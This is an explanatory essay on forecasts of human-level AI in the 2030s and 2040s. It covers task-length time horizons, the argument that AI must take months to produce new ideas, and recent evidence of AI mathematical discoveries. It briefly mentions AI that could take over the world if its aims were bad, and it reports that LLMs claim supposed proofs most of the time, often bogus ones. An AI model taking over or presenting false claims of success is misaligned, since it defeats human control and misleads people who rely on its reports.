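# Arguments for human-level AI in the 2030s and 2040s that do not extrapolate capability trends

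## What counts as a non-trend argument

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human beings. For many of the best-known ones, forecasters plot what AI systems could do in each of several years and extend the trend until it reaches a level that looks human. Other forecasters distrust the trend, or think it measures the wrong thing, so they consider how long it takes people to come up with important ideas, what current systems lack, or what investors seem to expect. Quite a few of them arrive at a date in the 2030s or 2040s.

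Forecasts of human-level AI in the 2030s and 2040s used to count as early. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years, while a "long" one meant no sign of human-level AI within thirty. By 2026, expecting it in ten to twenty years counted as having a long timeline.

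### The median date

Forecasts of human-level AI are usually reported to the public as a single year. That year is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that human-level AI exists, and it may differ from the most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord describes it, the most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves about a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. Most published forecasts are lopsided in this way because human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late.

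The shape of the forecast explains how someone can put the median in the 2040s and still take 2030 seriously. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster puts the median at the end of 2044, eighteen years away, and thinks the chance of arrival is the same in every year that begins without human-level AI. The chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is then 0.5^(*t*/18). After four years that is 0.86, which leaves a 14% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The same formula gives a 25% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2062. No real forecast would follow this formula exactly.

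Ord's own forecast is wider still. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, and he gives about one chance in five to the next five years. In Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), he kept the median at 2038 and added that he could not rule out nine months. He thinks "we don't know" sums up his view better than any year does. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety team give no median. They say they are highly uncertain about timing, but they find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030 and plan for that possibility. Their plan is also consistent with a median of 2045.

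### Which human level?

Human-level AI means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Cole Wyeth's post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* (2025) uses nearly the same words to define "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the term most forecasters use. Shah and colleagues set the bar at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", which doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. That is a much higher bar than matching a person, so his date of 2038 would presumably be earlier if he were forecasting human-level AI.

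The definition of human-level AI can shift forecasts by decades. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation will be automatable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, gives median dates of 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, based on answers from December 2024.

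The 56-year gap is hard to explain logically. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The survey paper does not establish why the gap is so large, but suggests that the definitions and the wording of the questions both contribute. Both survey definitions also include manual work, which the definition of human-level AI excludes. A survey date therefore cannot be used directly as a date for human-level AI, and a forecaster who switches definitions mid-argument can shift a forecast by decades without new evidence.

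Depending on the definition, the date of human-level AI may already have passed. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but he grants that the point is debatable. He compares the threshold to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley but hard to locate once walkers are in the mist.

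A system may exist for years before it changes the economy. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A median date, as defined above, refers only to the year in which the system exists.

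### Capability trends, input trends and the time horizon

A capability trend is a measured rise in what AI systems can do. The measure may be scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) or the length of the tasks that systems complete. Recent arguments about timelines rely mainly on task length, measured by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025.

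Suppose a payroll program pays some employees twice, and a competent programmer would need an hour to find and fix the fault. If a model succeeds at about half of all jobs of that length, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The hour refers to the programmer's working time, and the model might take four minutes or all night. A model with a one-hour horizon is not dependable at one-hour jobs, since it fails about half of them. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon roughly doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of faster growth towards the end.

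An input trend is a measured rise in what goes into AI, such as computing power, spending or researchers. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown roughly four to six times a year since 2010. That figure doesn't measure how much the extra computing power improves the models' abilities. Abilities could stall while inputs keep growing, or improve through a better method with no extra input. Growth in inputs may also slow. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord observes that part of the past growth came from companies spending more and turning existing chip production over to AI, and that neither can continue indefinitely.

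A non-trend argument is a ground for a median date that does not rest on extending a capability trend. This definition is a little broad, since it includes arguments that extend other trends, such as the revenue of AI companies. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) starts from revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. This counts as a non-trend argument because revenue is not a test of ability, though the method is much the same as extending a capability trend. The label is therefore not very informative without an account of how each argument gets its date.

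### Six arguments, and the trends inside them

| Argument | In a sentence | What supplies the date |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of idea-generation tasks | People take months or years to produce important new ideas, so AI must manage tasks of that length before it matches them. | A capability trend, the growth of the time horizon |
| Missing components | Current systems lack some necessary ability or technique, and researchers need time to find it. | A judgement about the pace of research |
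| Brains and evolution | The computation that brains perform, or that evolution needed to produce them, indicates how much training human-level AI requires. | An input trend, the growth of computing power |
| Base rates | The record of earlier technologies and earlier AI predictions shows how often such things arrive on schedule. | The frequency of past cases |
| Markets | Investors who expected human-level AI soon would drive up interest rates and perhaps some share prices. | Today's prices |
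| Surveys | AI researchers and practised forecasters have views on the date, and their combined opinion is evidence. | The respondents' answers |

Of the six arguments, the duration argument relies most on a capability trend. Wyeth holds that inventing an important new idea tends to take at least a month and possibly as long as a PhD thesis. A naive extension of METR's trend reaches tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. By allowing for longer tasks, Wyeth arrives at a range that runs to 2040, near his own median. (He added a note in 2026 that he seemed to have been wrong.) His claim about ideas sets the length of task AI must be able to do, but he needs METR's trend to estimate when AI will get there.

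Wyeth is not alone in this, because trend forecasts have the same need in reverse. They depend on a non-trend premise, often an unexamined one, about what point on the trend line counts as human-level. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues extend METR's line and then, by their own description, guess the time horizon at which AI could take over all of a company's coding. Ord objects that even a perfect extrapolation would leave this question open, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. Work on how long ideas take could therefore improve trend forecasts, even for readers who reject Wyeth's conclusion.

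Arguments from brains and evolution rely on a trend in inputs instead of a trend in capabilities. They use biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, then use growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to estimate when developers will be able to afford it. For example, a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which takes its training requirement from the same biological reasoning, gave 2040 with his original settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that the updated model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, a shift of roughly a decade with no new findings about brains.

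The other arguments do not require extrapolating a capability trend. Some start from a price, and others from a count of failed predictions, which does not change when METR publishes new results. Arguments from missing components are less clear-cut. The claim that something is lacking involves no trend, but the estimate of how soon someone will find it may rely on the recent speed of progress. Trends can also influence the people who answer surveys or trade in markets. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets often move quickly towards earlier dates after a major model release. Those forecasters are evidently watching capabilities, whatever other grounds they would give, so an average of their opinions also reflects the trend.

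### Three questions for each argument

*Is the premise true?* A premise about AI can be reasonable when someone writes it down and false two years later. Claims that AI lacks some necessary component have a poor record. Kokotajlo describes the last ten years as basically one vaunted limitation after another being overcome. He still takes two possible missing components seriously, learning continually from experience and learning from little data, and says he does not know how far off either is. The record is a reason to be suspicious of the next such claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

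Non-trend arguments differ in whether they yield a date or only "not soon". Someone may be right that AI lacks an essential idea and still have no reason to predict 2045, because the idea could be found next spring. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Romanian in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought it already exists or will arrive within five years. Those shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the respondents must have given both answers. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that some researchers who think a breakthrough is needed don't think AGI is decades away.

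Even a conclusive case for "not soon" can move a median by only a few years. For the earlier forecaster, with a constant yearly chance and a median at the end of 2044, proof that human-level AI will not arrive before the end of 2030 would move the median to 2048. If that forecaster's median had been the end of 2032, the same proof would move it to 2036. Moving it from there into the 2040s would take a further argument about how long the remaining progress will take.

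One can test whether an argument's date still depends on a trend by holding the premise fixed, changing the growth rate and seeing whether the year changes. Wyeth's year changes, and so did Davidson's. An argument may need some rate of progress to produce a date at all, so this dependence is not a fault in itself, but it does affect how much a second argument adds to a first. If one forecaster reaches 2040 from the size of the brain and another from the spending plans of AI companies, and both assume the same growth in computing power, a shortage of chips would make both wrong.

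## Dating human-level AI by how long new ideas take

Cole Wyeth, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, made the duration argument in 2025 in response to people who used METR's graph of time horizons to defend dates before 2030. In *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, he accepts the graph more or less as METR drew it and asks what length of task would count as human-level. He argues that human-level AI must be able to invent important new ideas, as people do, and that this means managing tasks that take between a month and the length of a PhD thesis. He starts from METR's projection that AI will manage tasks of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031, and he expects longer tasks to come later.

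Wyeth concludes that human-level AI might arrive "around mid-2030 to 2040". "Mid-2030" literally means the middle of 2030, but at least one commenter read it as the mid-2030s. The literal date falls inside METR's interval for one-month tasks, so it would apply to the ideas that take the least time.

People who expected human-level AI sooner replied that AI limited to engineering would still speed up AI research, so the trend would bend upwards long before any model had an idea that takes a month to develop. Wyeth thought this was circular because it assumes that rapid trial and error leads to human-level AI, which he did not believe.

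He also doubted METR's graph, which had few points and put two kinds of model on one line. By his reading, models trained only to predict text had levelled off around 2023 at tasks of a few minutes, and the later growth came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Wyeth regarded this as a form of search. Search programs had long played chess and Go above human level, and including them would have flattened the line. He was least sure of this objection, because reasoning models are much more general than any game-playing program.

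### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth did not explain in his 2026 note on the post why he thought he had been wrong, but he did in other comments. He had suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion caused by models overfitting to benchmarks, and had expected METR's measurements to show this before horizons reached eight hours. He also had a bet with Kokotajlo that depended on those measurements, which he conceded after METR published its score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then he thought very short timelines were more likely than not, though he still gave some probability to much later dates.

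He attributed the mistake mostly to misjudging methods. He had underestimated how far reasoning models would scale and doubted that the techniques that worked for text prediction would also work for reinforcement learning (training by reward). He also thought optimism might have stopped him from seeing how competent the AI companies were.

None of this affects his claim about ideas. When a commenter asked in 2025 what would convince him that AGI was coming before 2030, Wyeth's main answer was novel insights from AI models. He added that METR's results would also change his mind if they held up, which they did. But he later wrote that AI models had still produced no very convincing insights, and that his earlier self might yet turn out to be more right. His retraction is therefore good evidence that he misjudged the speed of the trend, but weak evidence about how long an idea takes.

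### Turning a task length into a date

To get a year from the argument, a forecaster needs the length of the task, the current horizon and the doubling time. The calculation is:

arrival date = today's date + doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the current horizon must double to equal the task.

METR's interval gives a range of dates for when AI could complete a one-month task. If a thesis takes five years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year, it takes 10,000 hours. That is 60 times as long as a month's work, or 5.9 more doublings. At the seven months per doubling that METR found for 2019 to 2025, those doublings take 3.4 years. Adding this to METR's interval, AI would reach thesis-length tasks between 2032 and 2034.

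The later of METR's dates for a one-month task is early 2031. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, they would double about fifteen more times by early 2040 and reach tasks that would take one person some 3,700 working years. Thesis-length tasks would arrive in 2040 if each doubling took about eighteen months. No plausible figure for how long an idea takes would move the date to 2040 at the seven-month rate, so the late end of Wyeth's range depends on the trend slowing down or on something that time horizons do not capture.

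The same calculation with 2026 figures gives an earlier date. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The doubling time has also shortened. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo puts it at 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland at 4.5. A thesis takes 625 times as long as a 16-hour task, so the horizon must double 9.3 times to reach it. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, which gives a date of about mid-2029.

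People who follow the figures closely underestimated the speed of this change. In January 2026 the best model measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast made that month that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the forecaster already thought that was too low.

The forecast date depends much less on how long an idea takes than on the doubling time. Suppose important ideas take 100,000 hours, which is ten times the thesis figure and about fifty years of full-time work. That adds 3.3 doublings, which take thirteen months at four months each. If the doubling time is eight months instead of four, the date for a thesis moves back by just over three years. With a four-month doubling time, a task would have to take more than six million hours to cause the same delay.

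A forecaster might also require AI to succeed more than half the time. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, two doublings below 16 hours. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the stricter standard delays the thesis date by about eight months, to early 2030. But even 50% may not be a lenient standard for research, since close to half of PhD students never get the degree, as a commenter on Wyeth's post points out.

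The table gives the year in which AI would reach each length, starting in May 2026 from 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%. The twelve-month column shows a hypothetical slowdown.

| Task | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 50% | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 80% | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 |
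| Thesis (10,000 hours) | 50% | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thesis (10,000 hours) | 80% | 2030 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Ten times a thesis (100,000 hours) | 50% | 2030 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Ten times a thesis (100,000 hours) | 80% | 2031 | 2034 | 2040 |

Only the most demanding combination of assumptions gives a median as late as 2040. A median in the mid-2030s is easier to reach, but it still requires the doubling time to become much longer than it was in 2026.

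### How far to trust the measurements

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, so the starting point of 16 hours is a minimum. If the true figure in May 2026 was 32 hours, every date at 50% success would be one doubling time earlier, which is four months on the fast trend.

The evidence used to be thin even below 16 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

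*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as if it were exactly known. ErnestScribbler allowed for failed attempts, tasks that few people tried, and tasks that nobody finished, whose length METR had to estimate some other way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date for a thesis by only about five months. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

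Extrapolation is a bigger worry than measurement error. According to Naam, the 80% horizon was a few seconds in early 2020, so reaching 4 hours took eleven or twelve doublings. Reaching thesis-length work would take about eleven more. A forecaster who expects that by 2030 is assuming that the horizon will double about as many times again, at a faster pace than since 2020, on tasks far longer than nearly all of those METR has tested.

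Some evidence also suggests that horizons are much shorter on real work. Naam finds, from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own researchers' use of AI, that at 80% success AI could manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

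Getting from sixteen minutes to the time a thesis takes requires 15.2 doublings. Counting from October 2026, AI would get there in late 2031 with four-month doublings, in 2035 with seven-month doublings and at the end of 2041 with twelve-month doublings. Of all the measurements, this one comes closest to supporting Wyeth's original range, but a few months of data is little evidence for a slower trend. The hours also aren't directly comparable, because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while companies' researchers know their own code. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A doctoral student starts as a newcomer and ends as an expert, so neither measure quite fits a thesis.

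### How long an important idea takes

Wyeth gives no data for his minimum of one month or for his comparison with a thesis. British doctorates usually take three or four years and American ones five or more, so a reasonable range is 6,000 to 14,000 hours, a difference of only 1.2 doublings. It is less clear that a doctorate is a single task.

A commenter on Wyeth's post argued that a PhD is many smaller tasks. Students break the project into pieces, get regular feedback and change course when something fails. Almost none of the pieces has to take more than a month, and deciding how to divide the work is itself a short task that recurs occasionally. On this view, an AI with a horizon of one week could complete a PhD in many fields if it had a competent supervisor to talk to every week.

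Wyeth replied that it was nearly impossible to create unexpected new knowledge this way. The commenter answered that a doctorate doesn't require such knowledge and that few students produce it. Wyeth largely conceded this about doctorates, but still weakly believed that human-level AI would need to create it. That seems right, so a thesis was the wrong test, because it shows several years of competent research and Wyeth's premise is about ideas that most theses don't contain.

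The one-week figure also implies that human-level AI arrived in about October 2026. AI would have reached forty-hour tasks by then if task length doubled every four months from 16 hours in May 2026. Few forecasters think human-level AI arrived then, so either a week is too short or METR's tasks leave out something that research needs.

Examples from AI research suggest that a good idea can come quickly but take a long time to carry out. Another commenter observed that it did not take genius to think of the method behind reasoning models, which is to reward a model for written-out reasoning that ends in a right answer. Getting the method to work took much longer. A smaller example is key-value caching, which saves a language model from repeating its earlier computation for every new word. A single change on 21 September 2017 added it to the original code of the transformer, the design behind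 most current language models. The date does not show how long the programmer had been thinking about it, but the idea probably took less than a month.

Other ideas took far longer than a doctorate. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years (roughly 14,000 working hours) to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after many highly skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. METR's method bases the length of a task on the people who complete it, so it would count the proof as a seven-year task, even though most mathematicians could not have done it at all. The time a successful person took is a poor guide to the difficulty of hard ideas because it leaves out everyone who failed.

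"How long an idea takes" can refer to several different quantities, and only some of them belong in the calculation.

METR measures working hours, and the 10,000 hours above are also an estimate of working hours. People take more calendar time than software to work the same number of hours, because they sleep and take weekends off. An AI that worked at a student's pace without stopping would get through 10,000 hours in about fourteen months. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully.

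Waiting for experiments takes calendar time, however fast the AI works. Programmers who use AI already report that their bottleneck is now waiting for results rather than writing code. Such waits would also delay the discovery that AI had reached the threshold. If AI becomes capable of thesis-length research in mid-2029 and the research needs a year of experiments, the first proof will come in 2030 or later.

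*Team effort* is the easiest measure to misuse. A project that takes fifty people a year requires 100,000 hours of work, but it is not necessarily a 100,000-hour task in METR's sense. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that cannot be trivially divided, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks. The calculation should use the length of the part that one person has to do from start to finish, and nobody has a good estimate of that for important ideas.

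### Kokotajlo's objection about long tasks

The calculation assumes that every doubling is equally hard. When METR published its trend in 2025, Kokotajlo argued that later doublings should be easier, because a finite number of skills separate long tasks from short ones. If a model can do one-hour jobs but not ten-hour jobs, it must lack some skill that begins to matter in between, such as keeping track of which parts are finished. Far fewer skills can begin to matter between one year and ten years than between six minutes and an hour. A system that could reliably do any ten-year project would hardly need another four doublings, and another two years, before it could do 160-year ones.

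Kokotajlo suggested, as an example, that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. Applied to the 2026 figures, this moves the date for thesis-length tasks from mid-2029 to mid-2028. If the first doubling takes four months, the whole infinite series takes 40 months, so AI could do tasks of any length by September 2029. If Kokotajlo is right, the date of human-level AI depends little on whether an important idea takes a month, the time needed for a thesis, or a lifetime.

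Several people disputed how the argument treats skills. A model may have every skill to some degree and get better at all of them, with no last one to acquire. Skills needed for long tasks may also take longer to learn, because records of people carrying out five-year projects are much scarcer than records of small bug fixes, and each one contains far more to process. In that case AI would not acquire skills at the steady rate the argument requires, and the later doublings could take as long as the earlier ones or longer.

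Kokotajlo also argued from the definition of human-level AI that the horizon trend must speed up. He reasoned that such an AI could do anything a person can do, however long it takes, so its horizon must be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. But under METR's definition, the horizon depends on tasks that somebody has completed, and a system that succeeded at half of all the ten-year projects people have ever finished might already surpass every individual person. A finite horizon would then be enough. The argument also gives no reason to expect an earlier date, because it assumes that human-level AI will arrive and infers the speed-up from that.

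The data are mixed. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises at a nearly constant rate per doubling.

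Fithian's result supports part of Kokotajlo's argument by confirming that doublings of task length can differ a lot in difficulty. But the leading models have already passed the easy stretch, and the fast growth while models were crossing it may inflate the overall trend. Beyond 30 minutes, the results show no sign of doublings getting easier, at least over the lengths METR has tested. Kokotajlo's claim is mainly about tasks that take months or years, which are longer than any in those tests.

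The trend could also change for a reason unrelated to skills, because AI may now be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that it is, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

### The length an automated coder needs

Wyeth chose his task length by considering how long new ideas take. Kokotajlo and Lifland have to guess the task length for a narrower milestone, which they call the automated coder. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

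Until early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder was three years. AI Futures Project reports in its April update that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the same update, his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The shorter requirement accounts for only part of the change. A three-year task (6,000 working hours) is 10.6 doublings from an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Those doublings take 58 months at the 5.5-month doubling time that the two had used before. Kokotajlo's new doubling time of four months cuts this by 16 months, to 42, and lowering the requirement to one year cuts it by another six, to 36. This simplified calculation leaves out the other parts of their model.

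It is a little odd that a new model's performance should change the requirement. The length of task an AI must handle to replace software engineers depends on the nature of software engineering, so one would expect it to stay the same as AI improves. Presumably Claude Opus 4.6 was more useful in practice than Kokotajlo had expected from a model with its measured horizon, and he concluded that his requirement was too high. That inference is reasonable, but it lets the capability trend affect the date twice, through the speed of growth and through the required task length. Wyeth's threshold is less vulnerable to this, since a new model's performance is not evidence about how long people take to have ideas.

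### Long tasks that need few new ideas

So far the calculation has used task length as a proxy for originality, but evidence from 2026 suggests that it is a poor one. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few ideas that are not already on the internet. It tentatively estimates that on 1 March 2026 publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks. That is about twenty times the horizon on METR's tasks, and the gap could be well over a hundredfold. The researcher had expected the gap to be about fourfold. The horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

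These jobs suit AI because the model can check its own progress. It writes a set of tests, changes the program, runs the tests and repeats until its budget runs out. When it makes a poor decision, a failed test usually exposes the mistake and the model can try again. On two software projects that would have taken people between 3 and 30 years, the AI did what looked like three to twelve months' worth of work. In one of them, its program came close to matching or beating a large commercial product in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The researcher had supplied an hour or two of written guidance, and had to restate the model's priorities and prompt it to continue.

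The same system did much worse at improving a piece of AI research that people had already optimised well. It made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. Redwood Research attributes this mainly to the system's weakness at finding good ideas and choosing which ones to pursue. The system spent most of its time on small adjustments.

By March 2026, models could do months of software work. They had already passed Wyeth's threshold of one month on these tasks, and perhaps the thesis too, yet they were still short of ideas. If length were all that kept AI from inventing important ideas, these models should have been close to inventing them. A long horizon is therefore not enough, which counts against Wyeth's argument as he stated it and against using a long horizon on software tasks to claim that human-level AI has arrived.

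The software tasks look shorter if length is measured differently. Suppose that an unlimited supply of people could work on a project, but each had to hand over to a newcomer after a fixed number of hours. The project's length is then the smallest number of hours per person that would still get it done. A program with good tests is easy to hand over, so a job that would take one engineer years might need only a few days from each person. An important idea, however, may need one person to hold the whole problem in mind for months. By this measure, Wyeth's minimum of one month could still be correct despite the software results.

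METR has started to test less mechanical work, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its latest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR can't calculate a time horizon or a doubling time from a success rate of zero.

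A rough version of Wyeth's argument can still be based on originality instead of length. If the week or so of progress on Redwood's research task counts as a 40-hour horizon in March 2026, a thesis is eight doublings away. This starting point is generous, because it rests on one result, whereas a 40-hour horizon means succeeding at half of all week-long tasks. Redwood Research suggests that judgement outside heavily trained areas improves mostly with pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a very large body of data, and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Doublings every eight to twelve months would give a date between mid-2031 and early 2034. If originality improved as fast as METR's software horizon, which doubles every four months, the date would be late 2028. The difference of up to five years depends entirely on how fast judgement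 improves, and Redwood's figure for that is only a guess.

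## Testing whether AI models produce new ideas

Forecasting how fast originality improves makes sense only if AI models already have some. In early 2025, Wyeth wrote that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) had memorised more than any person could, yet had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". METR's August 2026 survey of discovery rates, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying in April 2025 that the models "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery".

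According to the argument from absence, a person who knew as much as AI models do would presumably notice connections that nobody had published. If the models don't, they must lack something other than knowledge, and training them on more text may not supply it. Human-level AI would then arrive later, because somebody would first have to work out what is missing and how to build it.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski was not sure the observation was true and publicly asked for counterexamples. Wyeth predicted there were none. The early candidates were weak. Demski had heard a rumour that an LLM had diagnosed a chemist's failed synthesis and suggested a fix that worked, which the chemist could not find published anywhere. A Google system had proposed five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched a team's unpublished finding, but the team had apparently given the system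 a related paper of their own. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had used an LLM to write millions of programs, a few of which improved on a known result in combinatorics, but a sceptic replied that the LLM was just one part of a larger search.

Wyeth did say that a proof of any open mathematical conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. He set this standard before most of the evidence arrived, so it is a good one to start from.

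### What a fair test needs

Models may have met Wyeth's standard by early 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved since October 2025. Mostly the tools had found forgotten solutions in the literature, but in at least two cases an LLM constructed an original proof with little human input. Few mathematicians were impressed. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the Erdős problems, thinks many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only routine changes to known techniques.

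A convincing test therefore needs a problem that people have seriously tried to solve, with an answer that is absent from the training data. That absence is hard to guarantee. First Proof posed ten problems that its team of mathematicians had solved but not published. The team checked beforehand that LLMs had not already learned the answers, but a partial proof of one problem later turned up in an archived copy of a member's website.

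The key step should also come from the model rather than a human. METR points out that a simple prompt can hide a lot of human expertise, because people still chose the problem, trained the model and checked the answer.

Failed attempts matter just as much. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the Fields medallist Terence Tao on the evidence so far: "Successes are announced and failures are not." LLMs also rarely report failure. One of the First Proof organisers estimated that LLMs produce a supposed solution 90% of the time, and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, found most of the ones he looked at bogus. If a model claims a proof every time, its occasional successes are weak evidence of its ability until someone counts the attempts.

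### The unit distance conjecture

Better evidence came in May 2026. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, had given GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model ignored the usual starting point and found a proof less than a page long. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Bloom had listed among his top ten Erdős problems a month earlier.

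The problem, from 1946, is to arrange *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. In a grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edges has only four neighbours at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all of these into unit distances. Larger numbers with more prime factors of the right kind give each point even more such neighbours, and the number of pairs then grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than this, with the number of pairs always at most *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows.

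OpenAI's model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The construction starts by treating each grid point as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős stayed in this number system and used more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems, whose points form a lattice in many dimensions. It then projected part of each lattice onto the plane. Algebraic number theorists already knew that suitable number systems exist.

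According to OpenAI, this was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They report that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people later worked with another AI tool to improve the explanation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean version is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two earlier theorems without proving them.

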